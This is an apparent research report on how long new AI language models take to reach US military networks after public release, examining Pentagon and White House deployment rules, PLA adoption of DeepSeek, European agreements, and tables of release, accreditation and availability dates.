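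Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to be suitable for combat. The Pentagon is testing other tools for that purpose.

This is a statement of intent, and the Pentagon has insisted on being free to use commercial AI for any lawful purpose. The ban on classified data is probably the stronger barrier, because a targeting officer who works with secret intelligence cannot lawfully enter it into an IL5 chatbot, whatever the contract allows.

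Office work is harder to distinguish from missions in logistics and disaster relief. If Northern Command used ChatGPT to plan the delivery of supplies after a real hurricane, that would count as mission use. No such case is on record for ChatGPT Mil or Grok on GenAI.mil.

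## The 30-day rule and access before release

ChatGPT Mil opened on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026 with GPT-5.4, although OpenAI already had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The Pentagon did not name the version in its launch announcement, but a person familiar with OpenAI's work identified both models to Vincent and said staff would get the newer one "soon". Nearly eight months earlier, Hegseth had told the department to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release.

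In June, Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt new models faster. In a separate order the same week, he called for a voluntary program that would give the government access to some models before release. Some press accounts confuse the two orders. Hegseth's target and Trump's voluntary program both involve a 30-day period.

### What Hegseth ordered

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth directs the CDAO to agree with AI companies on a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed" within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026, under "AI Model Parity"). He also makes this 30-day limit a primary criterion for future model purchases.

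Because the rule uses the word "enables", the CDAO complies if it could put a new model on its networks within 30 days, even if the department then decides to wait or to skip that model. Holland & Knight's summary kept the word, but others dropped it. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that the latest models "must be deployed" within 30 days, and a summary from Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies, used the phrase "mandates deployment".

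Their reading of the rule as a duty to deploy has some basis, because Hegseth also wrote that the department must have the "latest and greatest AI models deployed for our warfighters". He clearly expects deployment, but his instruction to the CDAO lets the department keep an older model if its successor is worse at, for example, summarizing intelligence reports. A duty to deploy would force the department to install the new model anyway.

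Hegseth set no deadline for the CDAO to have the schedule in place, though elsewhere in the memorandum he allowed 180 days for new contract language and 90 days for tests of models' objectivity. The 30-day criterion covers future purchases, so the agreements that OpenAI, Google and xAI signed in 2025 did not have to meet it. Hegseth also did not say whether a vendor must meet the target on every network or only on an unclassified one. It is unclear when the 30 days start if a laboratory first gives a model to selected customers and opens it to everyone else weeks later.

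He also did not explain how to weigh speed against quality. A contracting officer may have to choose between a supplier that can deliver a weaker model in 10 days and one that can deliver a better model in 60.

### Faster approvals

Hegseth named GenAI.mil as one of seven "pace-setting projects" and wants it to offer leading models at all classification levels. Besides its monthly reports on deployment speed, the CDAO must measure how much people use each project's tools and how the tools affect missions. Future funding depends mainly on those two measures. The strategy doesn't call for separate figures for each model version, which anyone checking the 30-day target would need.

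Three other measures in the strategy address delays in approval and integration:

- The CDAO and the chief information officer are to speed up reciprocity between offices that issue authorities to operate (ATOs).
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in law, and can pass other obstacles up the chain for a decision.
- Program managers must insist on modular systems, so that another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help.

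The third would have helped in 2026, when Palantir and Pentagon developers had to rebuild software around the models that replaced Claude.

The board could drop a duplicate Pentagon form, but it could not exempt a system from federal law, which requires agencies to run security programs based on national standards. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, also discusses the 30-day target alongside binding rules in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which the board cannot waive either.

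Reciprocity has disappointed reformers for years. Carroll proposes reversing the default, so that a system that met published security standards could be used across the services as soon as any defense or intelligence official granted it an ATO. She would exclude nuclear command systems and a few other high-risk programs. Hegseth asked for faster reciprocity on behalf of "pace-pushing leaders", which seems closer to help with individual cases than to a new default.

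The Pentagon is also testing AI agents that write ATO paperwork. Stanley told a conference in mid-2026 that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks that now require people to type "massive pages of documents every time", according to GovCIO Media. The agents could help with model updates, where much of the paperwork repeats what was filed for the previous version. They would help less with a new supplier that is still looking for an official with the authority and time to review its system. Carroll finds that reformers have barely changed this early stage of the process.

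She supports using AI in security reviews, including automated "red teams" that continuously attack a system to find its weaknesses. But she warns that an agent collecting assessments from many systems would also collect their vulnerabilities in one place, and that reviewers might trust its conclusions too readily. She would first try assessment-sharing agents on low-impact unclassified systems.

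Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in June that her office was already overhauling the ATO process, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. She wants continuous monitoring to replace periodic checks. Depending on the details, an office might then be able to change a model and watch the results without preparing a new file.

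Davies still requires formal approval in some cases. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under an instruction that took effect on September 8, programmers working on the department's proprietary software may use only AI services with formal security approval. Teams must also record which models and versions they use to write or test software. If the Pentagon published those records, outsiders could calculate the version gap for its programming tools.

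### NSPM-11

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the aim as "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff can use.

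The 120-day deadline is for changing the procurement process. Trump set no limit on how old a model may be when staff receive it, and wrote only that staff should get the most advanced models "without delay".

Another provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects an intelligence analyst from a model that suddenly behaves differently in the middle of an operation, but it could slow updates because the government must approve each significant one.

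Trump also gave White House officials 90 days to plan how agencies would get enough computing power, including high-security facilities. He gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Common methods could save time if offices accepted each other's results, which is less likely when each runs its own tests.

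The 120 days ended on October 3. No public procurement update under NSPM-11 is known, although the agencies may have changed their procedures internally. The testing methods also needed White House review before publication.

The Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI in October, as *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* reported on October 23 (Harper, 2026). That guidance implements a separate Trump order against "woke AI" and the budget office's instructions for carrying out that order, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. It supplies contract language on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and gives vendors 15 business days to answer a written notice about an output that may break the rules. It may slow some purchases, since vendors could have to provide more documents, though offices can adapt the requirements to the risk.

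### Executive Order 14409 and early access

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, is the source of the government's early access to models. NSPM-11 contains no such provision. The order is mainly about cybersecurity, and Trump gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the program. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes roughly this sequence:

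1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
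4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing system.

The 30 days of early government access run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that the government would get access up to 30 days before developers release the models "more broadly", which a reader could easily take to mean public release. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) wrongly placed the early access in NSPM-11 and wrongly counted the 30 days back from public release.

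In a hypothetical case, a developer gives the NSA access to a model on March 1, gives it to trusted partners, a group of banks and power companies, on March 31, and releases it to the public on April 30. The NSA gets the model 30 days before the trusted partners and 60 days before the public, so its lag measured from public release is minus 60 days.

A negative lag for NSA testers does not show that troops got the model early. The testers examine what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended computer. They might use it on the developer's servers, under agreements that restrict how they use it. An Army planner still needs a copy on a military network, approval for the data it will handle, and an account. The availability lag on that network continues until those are in place, even though the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, already has access.

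Early testing could still help the Pentagon meet its 30-day target. The NSA also looks for security weaknesses when the Pentagon prepares models for GenAI.mil, so it could start that work before the public release. But the order does not provide for this, and the two kinds of testing cover different risks, since a model that is poor at hacking may still leak files when connected to a badly designed system.

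### Testing the target against 2026 releases

The table lists Grok and the named OpenAI and Google models, with the best evidence of each model's arrival. It includes two models from December 2025 because they were new when Hegseth issued the strategy. "Met" would require dated evidence that defense users could open the model on a government network within 30 days of its public release. "Not shown" means the evidence does not settle whether that happened.

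| Model | Public release | Evidence of arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Microsoft offered it to classified users on January 15, after about five weeks | Missed by a few days |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | December 2025 | The Pentagon announced it for GenAI.mil on April 27, after about four months | Missed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | GenAI.mil users received the full release in April, after about eight weeks | Missed |
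| GPT-5.4 | By mid-June 2026 | ChatGPT Mil offered it on August 31, at least 76 days later | Missed on GenAI.mil |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | By August 31, 2026 | OpenAI's source said on August 31 that it was coming "soon" | Not shown |
| Grok versions released in 2026 | Various | Grok opened on GenAI.mil on August 31, but the Pentagon did not name the version | Not shown |

None of the six entries counts as meeting the 30-day target. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest among the models released after the strategy, because GenAI.mil users could try a preview several weeks before the full release. Google met the target with an unfinished product if the preview took four weeks to arrive, but missed it if the preview took five.

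The GPT-5.4 result does not depend on the exact release date. Defense One (2026) described the model on June 16 as OpenAI's latest, and Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* says federal users had gained access to it that month through Amazon's government cloud. Some defense office may have used it through that cloud before August, but neither article names one.

GPT-5.6 Terra was still not on GenAI.mil on August 31. The Pentagon therefore also missed the 30-day deadline for this model if OpenAI released it before August, but still had time if OpenAI released it in August.

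The results do not prove that the CDAO disobeyed Hegseth. He asked for the ability to deploy within 30 days, and a late arrival could in principle reflect a decision to wait. The contracts would be better evidence because they should contain the delivery terms, but the Pentagon has not published them. Officials also had little time to change anything before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February.

Another reason GPT-5.4 is a harsh test is that its arrival was a first installation, not an update. The time ChatGPT Mil takes to move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 would better measure how fast the Pentagon can update a model, and it could be much shorter.

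Some models may have reached classified networks in under 30 days without public notice, since the Pentagon does not name the versions that replaced Claude there. But officials have good reason to publicize a model that arrived that quickly, at least if it arrived on an unclassified portal, and no such announcement is publicly known.

### The case for a fixed target

Hegseth mainly argues that military AI is a race and that old models put American forces at a disadvantage. A fixed number of days also gives vendors a reason to build a fast update route before they bid, and it gives Congress something to check. The wording in NSPM-11, "without delay", is much harder to enforce.

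Slow approval can also lead to deaths. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while fixes for known problems waited for an ATO. The officer was talking about military software in general, and a new language model may introduce new faults as well as fix old ones, but the example shows that keeping the existing version is not always safer.

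The current reviews may provide less safety than their length suggests. Carroll argues that assessors seldom understand all of the technology, the threats, the mission and the paperwork, which produces "compliance theater". If she is right, the Pentagon could cut some of the paperwork without losing much protection, especially if it spent part of the time saved on testing the system by attacking it.

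### Worries about testing in 30 days

In the strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. He offered no evidence and did not say how poorly aligned a model must be for the department to hold it back. NSPM-11, issued five months later, requires both speed and rigorous testing but does not specify which takes priority if a model is not ready by day 30. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported growing pressure from Senator Warren to investigate whether the administration was moving too fast without adequate safeguards.

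The amount of work is also a problem. If three laboratories each released a major model every two months and the Pentagon spent the full 30 days testing each one, testers would have 18 models a year and would be working on an average of one and a half at any time. If they had to repeat the tests on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, they would be running an average of between four and five tests at once. They would need enough computing power and cleared staff to do this, as would the offices that have to check their own prompts and workflows against each new version.

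Stanley's approach is to field a tool when it is about 80 percent ready, find out what is broken and fix it. This suits a chatbot that drafts memos, because the writer can correct a bad sentence before anyone else sees it. It is riskier for a model that summarizes intelligence for a targeting staff, because an error may pass through several people before anyone checks the summary against the original report.

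The Pentagon could give volunteers the new version within 30 days while everyone else keeps the old one until testing is finished. It did something similar when GenAI.mil users tried the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same arrangement would be harder on secret networks, where chips are already scarce.

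## The lag in China and in Europe

Hegseth's case for the 30-day target assumes a race, and China is the obvious rival. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) showed interest soon after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A military procurement document mentioned DeepSeek in February, and in March a PLA hospital announced that it was installing a version of R1. No dated case of PLA staff using a language model in an operation has come to light, so the Chinese evidence covers only the early stages between release and mission use.

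### What open weights change

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, as Meta has done with Llama and Alibaba with many of its Qwen models. Anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so a military that wants to use one of those models has to arrange it with the laboratory or with a cloud provider that has access.

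A technician can download an open-weight model, check the files and carry them into an air-gapped network on approved storage within a day, and nobody has to negotiate a contract first. But finding chips, getting security approval, connecting the model to the organization's files and testing it can take as long as they would with a closed model.

Open weights also weaken the developer's control. Meta's terms banned military use of Llama, but Pomfret and Pang (2024) note in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the company had limited ways to enforce the ban because the model was already public. A Meta executive told them that Chinese military researchers' use of Llama was unauthorized.

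In the United States, open-weight models still needed approval. After Meta dropped its objection to American national security use, it still relied on contractors to handle the security and procurement requirements, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. Amazon's government cloud received approval to offer Meta's open-weight Llama models for sensitive unclassified data in June 2025, at the same time as Claude, a closed model.

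### ChatBIT and other early models

The best-documented Chinese case before DeepSeek is ChatBIT, a version of Llama adapted for military intelligence. Six researchers described it in a June 2024 paper. Two of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

The lag for ChatBIT depends on which Llama model the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but give a release date of February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama; Llama 2 came out that July. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also mentions Llama 2, but it describes a model trained on one trillion tokens and links it to Meta's February 2023 paper, details that fit the first Llama. The interval from release to publication was therefore probably about 16 months, or 11 if the researchers did use Llama 2. ChatBIT may have been in working order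 well before the paper was published in June 2024, since academic papers take months to write and publish.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is somewhat unfair, because fine-tuning a model that Meta had already trained takes far less data than training a new one. As a Meta executive, she also had a reason to play down the PLA's use of the company's model.

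ChatBIT's test results were modest, however. It beat Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, on two standard measures of translation and summary quality. In one example, it correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory while Vicuna got it wrong. When the paper appeared, Vicuna was more than a year old, and Meta had released Llama 3 in April 2024. If ChatBIT used the first Llama, it was about 14 months behind Meta's best public model.

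According to Cheung, the researchers argued that ChatBIT was ready to answer military questions and support operations. But in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) notes that they also wrote in their paper that current language models are unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence because of hallucinations. The researchers may have meant only models without military training. Pomfret and Pang found no statement in the paper that anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

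DataExa, a Chinese contractor whose reported customers include several branches of the PLA, advertised a "military large model" in November 2023, nine months after the first Llama came out. Haver concludes that DataExa's model probably drew on several open models, including Llama. The evidence is a press release and a promotional video, which don't establish that any unit received the product.

### DeepSeek from January 2025

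The lags in the table start from the release of R1. Some of the organizations may have used V3, which DeepSeek released a month earlier, in which case their lags would be longer.

| Event in 2025 | Date | Days since R1's release | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known PLA or defense-industry procurement document to name DeepSeek | February | 12–39 | Intent to buy |
| State-owned arms maker Norinco unveils a vehicle said to run on DeepSeek | February | 12–39 | An exhibit |
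| Contractor TRS announces that it has added R1 to its software | March 11 | 50 | A product on offer |
| PLA hospital announces that it is installing R1-70B | March 1–23 | 40–62 | Probably availability to some doctors |
| University reports tests of a DeepSeek-based battle simulator | May | 101–131 | A laboratory trial |

The general hospital of the Central Theatre Command, which is responsible for the defense of Beijing, is the best case of availability because the report names a user, a model and a place. Daily Excelsior's *China's PLA deploys AI tool 'DeepSeek' in military hospitals, non-combat functions*, datelined March 23, says the announcement came "earlier this month". According to The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military*, the hospital said R1-70B would suggest treatment plans to doctors and that all data would stay on local servers.

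R1-70B is almost certainly a smaller model that DeepSeek released on the same day as the full R1, made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. Its name indicates 70 billion parameters, while the full R1 has 671 billion. The PLA's first well-dated DeepSeek installation was therefore probably an American model with Chinese training. It was also weaker than R1, so the doctors did not get DeepSeek's best model despite the short lag.

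Treatment advice does not count as mission use. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described hospitals as a "controlled environment for experimentation" before riskier uses. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, says the PLA was using DeepSeek in non-combat roles and exploring whether it would suit combat.

TRS may have supplied the PLA with an earlier DeepSeek model for intelligence work. According to Haver, TRS said in its annual report for 2024 that it had adopted one that April, and it listed "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities among the customers for its open-source intelligence model. If this is right, some Chinese military users had a DeepSeek-based tool before R1 existed. However, Haver warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate.

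### Requests for DeepSeek

Researchers agree that military interest in DeepSeek grew quickly, but they count different things. Haver found more than 150 references in PLA and defense-industry procurement documents by late May 2025, a total that counts some documents more than once. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, October 2025) lists dozens of separate documents over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders naming DeepSeek and only one naming Qwen.

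The requests also cover work outside hospitals. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a March 2025 notice in which a unit in Anhui Province asked for DeepSeek to be connected to a cyber training range, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information, analyze flight paths and compare images.

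IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) covers a report by two US House committees that cites a July 10 notice for a cyber range with the same two functions. The two notices could belong to separate projects or to two stages of one purchase, so counting notices can overstate the number of systems.

The committees also found an October 2024 request to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, three months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have sped up a process that was already under way. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) cannot show whether it did, because the study's sample of several thousand PLA requests ends in December 2024, before R1 came out.

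The PLA needs chips to run even free models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which American rules bar from export to China, to run research with DeepSeek and Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick could not tell from the notices how many American chips the PLA uses. Cheung and Lau describe a growing business in Chinese hardware, led by contractors such as Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its systems on Huawei processors. If such a contractor takes six months to deliver the servers, the PLA must wait that long to run a model on them, even if it downloaded the model in an afternoon.

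Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined, but state-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing PLA ties were the leading winners in CSET's set of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Cheung and Lau suggest that private firms respond faster to a changing market. Open weights may also help, since a small firm can build on DeepSeek without the laboratory's cooperation.

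### The limits of tenders, patents and papers

A tender is evidence that a unit wanted something, an award shows that it chose a supplier, and a patent application may describe a system that nobody builds. Reuters could not establish that all the products in its documents existed, and the House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

The published results are also hard to check. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same work would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. Human planners would never examine 10,000 scenarios, so a more useful test would be whether the system recommends better plans than they do.

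Some Chinese military researchers are skeptical. Cheung and Lau report complaints about unstable response times, small test samples and over-aggressive target assignments. They say pilot projects have begun in some cases but call adoption "nascent". The PLA's artillery academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and recommended the "more compact" V3. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the academy may have been thinking of R1's longer reasoning, which takes more computing for each answer.

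Procurement records can make the lag look longer or shorter than it was. A unit that downloads DeepSeek onto servers it already owns doesn't need to issue a tender, and the PLA doesn't have to advertise its most secret purchases. Some military users may have had R1 within days of its release without any public record of it.

The PLA's researchers also use American models that they cannot download. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that they have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train their own. The usual method is distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. The PLA can gain some of a closed model's abilities this way, but an availability lag would not measure this transfer because the American model never reaches a Chinese military network.

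### European agreements

European governments have mostly obtained AI through suppliers. NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir, the French armed forces ministry has an agreement with the French laboratory Mistral, and the British defence ministry has one with Google Cloud. The signing dates alone are not enough to calculate the lag for any of them.

NATO bought a platform and the British ministry made its agreement with a cloud provider, so neither date shows when staff could first use a particular language model.

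France's case is different because Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models. French forces could use those models before signing an agreement with Mistral, but they would need an agreement before using its closed models. A single date for "France adopting Mistral" would combine these two cases.

Alliances face a delay that national forces don't, because members must agree on which data to share and who may see the results. In *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report on AI decision support for the United States and its allies, CSET found that the main obstacles were political or bureaucratic. Open weights would not remove these obstacles, because two allies with the same model could still spend a year negotiating over the intelligence they put into it.

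### Comparison with the American cases

The Chinese and American cases can be compared directly only at first availability, and even then only roughly. The PLA hospital announced its R1-70B installation 40 to 62 days after the model's release. Gemini 3.1 Pro took about eight weeks to reach GenAI.mil, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 134 to 140 days to reach Palantir's secret-level platform. The hospital's lag is close to Gemini's, but the hospital was installing a small model for its own doctors, while Google was updating a portal with more than a million users. A fairer American counterpart would be a single military hospital or laboratory that installed an open model on its own servers.

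The hospital is also one of the fastest known Chinese cases, and the adoption dates of many other PLA organizations are unknown, so its lag is weak evidence of how long a typical unit waited.

Accreditation lags cannot be compared without the dates when Chinese officials approved models for classified data. The hospital said it had authorized its installation but did not describe the review.

The PLA's use of AI models in missions is even harder to document. Chinese reporters have far less freedom to publish leaks like those that revealed Claude's use in Venezuela and Iran, and the PLA fought no comparable campaign during this period. By late November 2026, 22 months after R1's release, there was no documented mission use, though some may have gone unreported.

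## The cases compared

In the American cases, models reached a government network between five weeks and almost 14 months after their public release. The table lists the dates. The release dates of the five newest named models come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models.

| Model and network | Public release | Agreement | Accreditation | Availability | First documented mission use | Known intervals |
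|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Microsoft's top-secret cloud | March 14, 2023 | Through Microsoft | January 16, 2025, if the service still included GPT-4 | May 2, 2024, for testing | None known | Release to installation: 415 days. Installation to accreditation: 259 days |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft's IL4 and IL5 service | May 13, 2024 | Through Microsoft | By September 3, 2024 | Unknown | None known | Release to accreditation: at most 113 days |
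| GPT-4o, Microsoft's top-secret cloud | May 13, 2024 | Through Microsoft | January 16, 2025 | Unknown | None known | Release to accreditation: 248 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Palantir's secret-level platform | June 20, 2024 | Announced November 7, 2024 | Platform already accredited, date unknown | November 1–7, 2024 | January 2026, Claude version unknown | Release to availability: 134–140 days. Availability to mission use: about 14 months |
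| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amazon's IL4 and IL5 service | June 20, 2024 | Unknown | June 2025 | Unknown | None known | Release to accreditation: about 12 months |
| Claude Gov, partners' platforms | Base model unknown | Unknown | Unknown | March 2025 | Possibly January 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.2, Microsoft's classified clouds | December 11, 2025 | Through Microsoft | Service already accredited | January 15, 2026 | None known | Release to availability: 35 days |
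| First Gemini version on GenAI.mil | Version unknown | July 14, 2025 | Unknown | December 9, 2025 | None known | Agreement to availability: 148 days |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, GenAI.mil | December 17, 2025 | July 14, 2025 | Unknown | By April 27, 2026 | None known | Release to availability: at most 131 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GenAI.mil | February 19, 2026 | July 14, 2025 | Unknown | By April 23, 2026 | None known | Release to availability: about 8 weeks, at most 63 days |
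| GPT-5.4, GenAI.mil | March 5, 2026 | June 16, 2025 | By August 31, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | None known | Release to availability: 179 days |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, GenAI.mil | July 9, 2026 | June 16, 2025 | Unknown | Unfinished on August 31, 2026 | None known | Release to availability: more than 53 days |
| Grok, GenAI.mil | Version unknown | July 14, 2025 | By August 31, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | None known | Agreement to availability: 413 days |
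| Claude, GenAI.mil | No version named | July 14, 2025 | June 2025, on Amazon's cloud | Barred since March 2026 | None | None |
| ChatGPT and Grok, replacing Claude in Maven | Versions unknown | By May 1, 2026 | Unknown | By September 10, 2026 | No operation named | Order to availability: at most 195 days |
| DeepSeek R1-70B, PLA hospital | January 20, 2025 | Not needed | Unknown | Probably March 1–23, 2025 | None known | Release to availability: 40–62 days |

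According to Epoch, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Terra on July 9, so the 30 days allowed by the target ended on August 8, more than three weeks before ChatGPT Mil opened without that model. Epoch also dates the release of GPT-5.5 to April 23, so GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's latest model in mid-June, when Defense One called it the latest.

No row has every date. Claude is the only model with a documented use on a mission. About three-quarters of the time between the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that use passed after Claude became available on a secret network. The true share may be much smaller, since staff could have used Claude on missions earlier without anyone reporting it.

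The models on American classified networks all arrived through companies that already ran systems there, either Microsoft or Palantir with Amazon. Microsoft had more work left to do because it had to build a new service for GPT-4, while Palantir had a platform ready for Claude.

Only six American rows have both a release date and an actual or latest possible availability date for a named version. Three of those models come from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Six cases are too few to measure how much each of five explanations contributes, especially since any two differ in several ways, but a single case can still count against an explanation.

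### First installations and updates

OpenAI's models on Microsoft's classified clouds are the best evidence that updates are faster than first installations. GPT-4 reached those clouds 415 days after release and GPT-5.2 reached them after 35 days, with the same supplier and the same kind of network.

Those two cases are 20 months apart, though, and Microsoft may have become faster with experience. GenAI.mil offers a comparison within one year. Google updated the portal with Gemini 3.1 Pro about eight weeks after the model's release, while GPT-5.4, which came with the first installation of ChatGPT, took 179 days to reach the portal.

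The Pentagon announced Gemini 3.0 Flash 131 days after its release, a long lag for an update to a product already on the portal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took only a few days longer to reach a secret network for the first time. The same announcement included Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose lag was half as long, so technical obstacles probably don't explain all of Flash's delay. Google or the Pentagon may have seen little reason to hurry with a cheaper, less capable model.

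### Platforms that were already accredited

Claude's arrival on Palantir's platform best supports this explanation. Palantir had an accredited environment that could host a model, and Claude was available there about three months before DISA approved Microsoft's new service at the same accreditation level.

ChatGPT Mil had some of the same advantages but took much longer to launch. It launched 203 days after the announcement, even though GenAI.mil was already running at IL5.

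An accredited cloud therefore helps a supplier less than an accredited system that already has a place for what the supplier wants to add. If an application already sends prompts to one approved model, adding another is a limited change. A complete chatbot needs more review, even in the same data center. This explanation overlaps with the previous one because updates usually go into systems that officials have already approved.

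### Unclassified and classified networks

GPT-4o provides the cleanest comparison between networks because the model, the company and the service were the same. Microsoft had approval to offer it for sensitive unclassified work within 113 days of its release, but needed 248 days for top-secret work.

The order was reversed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became available on a secret network in under five months, while Amazon needed about a year to get it approved for sensitive unclassified data. GPT-5.2 also fits the pattern poorly, since it reached classified users faster than any named model is known to have reached GenAI.mil.

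Classification clearly adds work, but the supplier's route onto a network can matter more.

### Contract disputes

The dispute over terms best explains Claude's absence from GenAI.mil, since Amazon already had approval to offer Claude at the portal's security level. This explanation fits Grok worst, because Grok took 413 days from agreement to launch without any publicly known dispute over its terms.

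A dispute also does little to speed up the removal of a model that people already use. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the March 6 removal order allowed exemptions for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. Only Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, could grant one, and the office requesting it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. No list of exemptions is public, but exemptions could explain some of the use that continued after the deadline.

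Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the long time taken to remove Claude showed "these things are not just plug and play", according to MyJoyOnline. In this case the dispute determined when the replacement began, but the amount of software built around Claude probably had more influence on how long it took.

### Computing capacity on classified networks

GPT-4 is the best evidence that hardware can delay a first installation, because Microsoft's 18 months of preparation included overhauling a supercomputer. Microsoft later had enough capacity to offer GPT-5.2 on classified clouds within five weeks, which is the best evidence against a general hardware shortage severe enough to keep new models out. However, the company did not say how many people could use GPT-5.2 at once.

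Unclassified networks also need chips. The former defense official who spoke to Nextgov/FCW said that finding them was part of preparing a model for GenAI.mil. Google had an easier start because it could use its commercial cloud. Karen Dahut, who heads its public-sector business, told Nextgov/FCW that the portal gained a million users in a month with "zero latency issues and zero downtime", though she was promoting the product.

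A chip shortage is more likely to delay wide availability than first availability, because a few machines can serve a small group of analysts. No public record gives both dates for a classified network, so it is not yet possible to estimate how many days of delay the computing bottleneck Stanley warned about would cause.

### Converting months into capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

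Microsoft installed GPT-4 on the top-secret cloud in May 2024, almost 14 months after the model's release. GPT-4 scores 126.2. The best public model at the time, an updated GPT-4 Turbo, scores 127.6, and GPT-4o, which came out 11 days after the installation, scores 128.8. The top-secret network was therefore only one to three points behind the best public models.

The next table gives the same calculation for other cases. It uses Epoch's September 2026 data and counts models from every laboratory, including some that the Pentagon had no arrangement to use.

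| Model and network | Date | Model's score | Best public model on that date | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, top secret | May 2, 2024 | 126.2 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, IL4 and IL5 | September 3, 2024 | 128.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, secret | November 1–7, 2024 | 130.0 | o1-mini, 136.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o, top secret | January 16, 2025 | 128.8 | o1, 142.7 | 13.9 |
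| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IL4 and IL5 | June 2025 | 130.0 | o3 or o3-pro, 147.1–147.5 | About 17 |
| GPT-5.2, classified clouds | January 15, 2026 | 153.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 1.8 |
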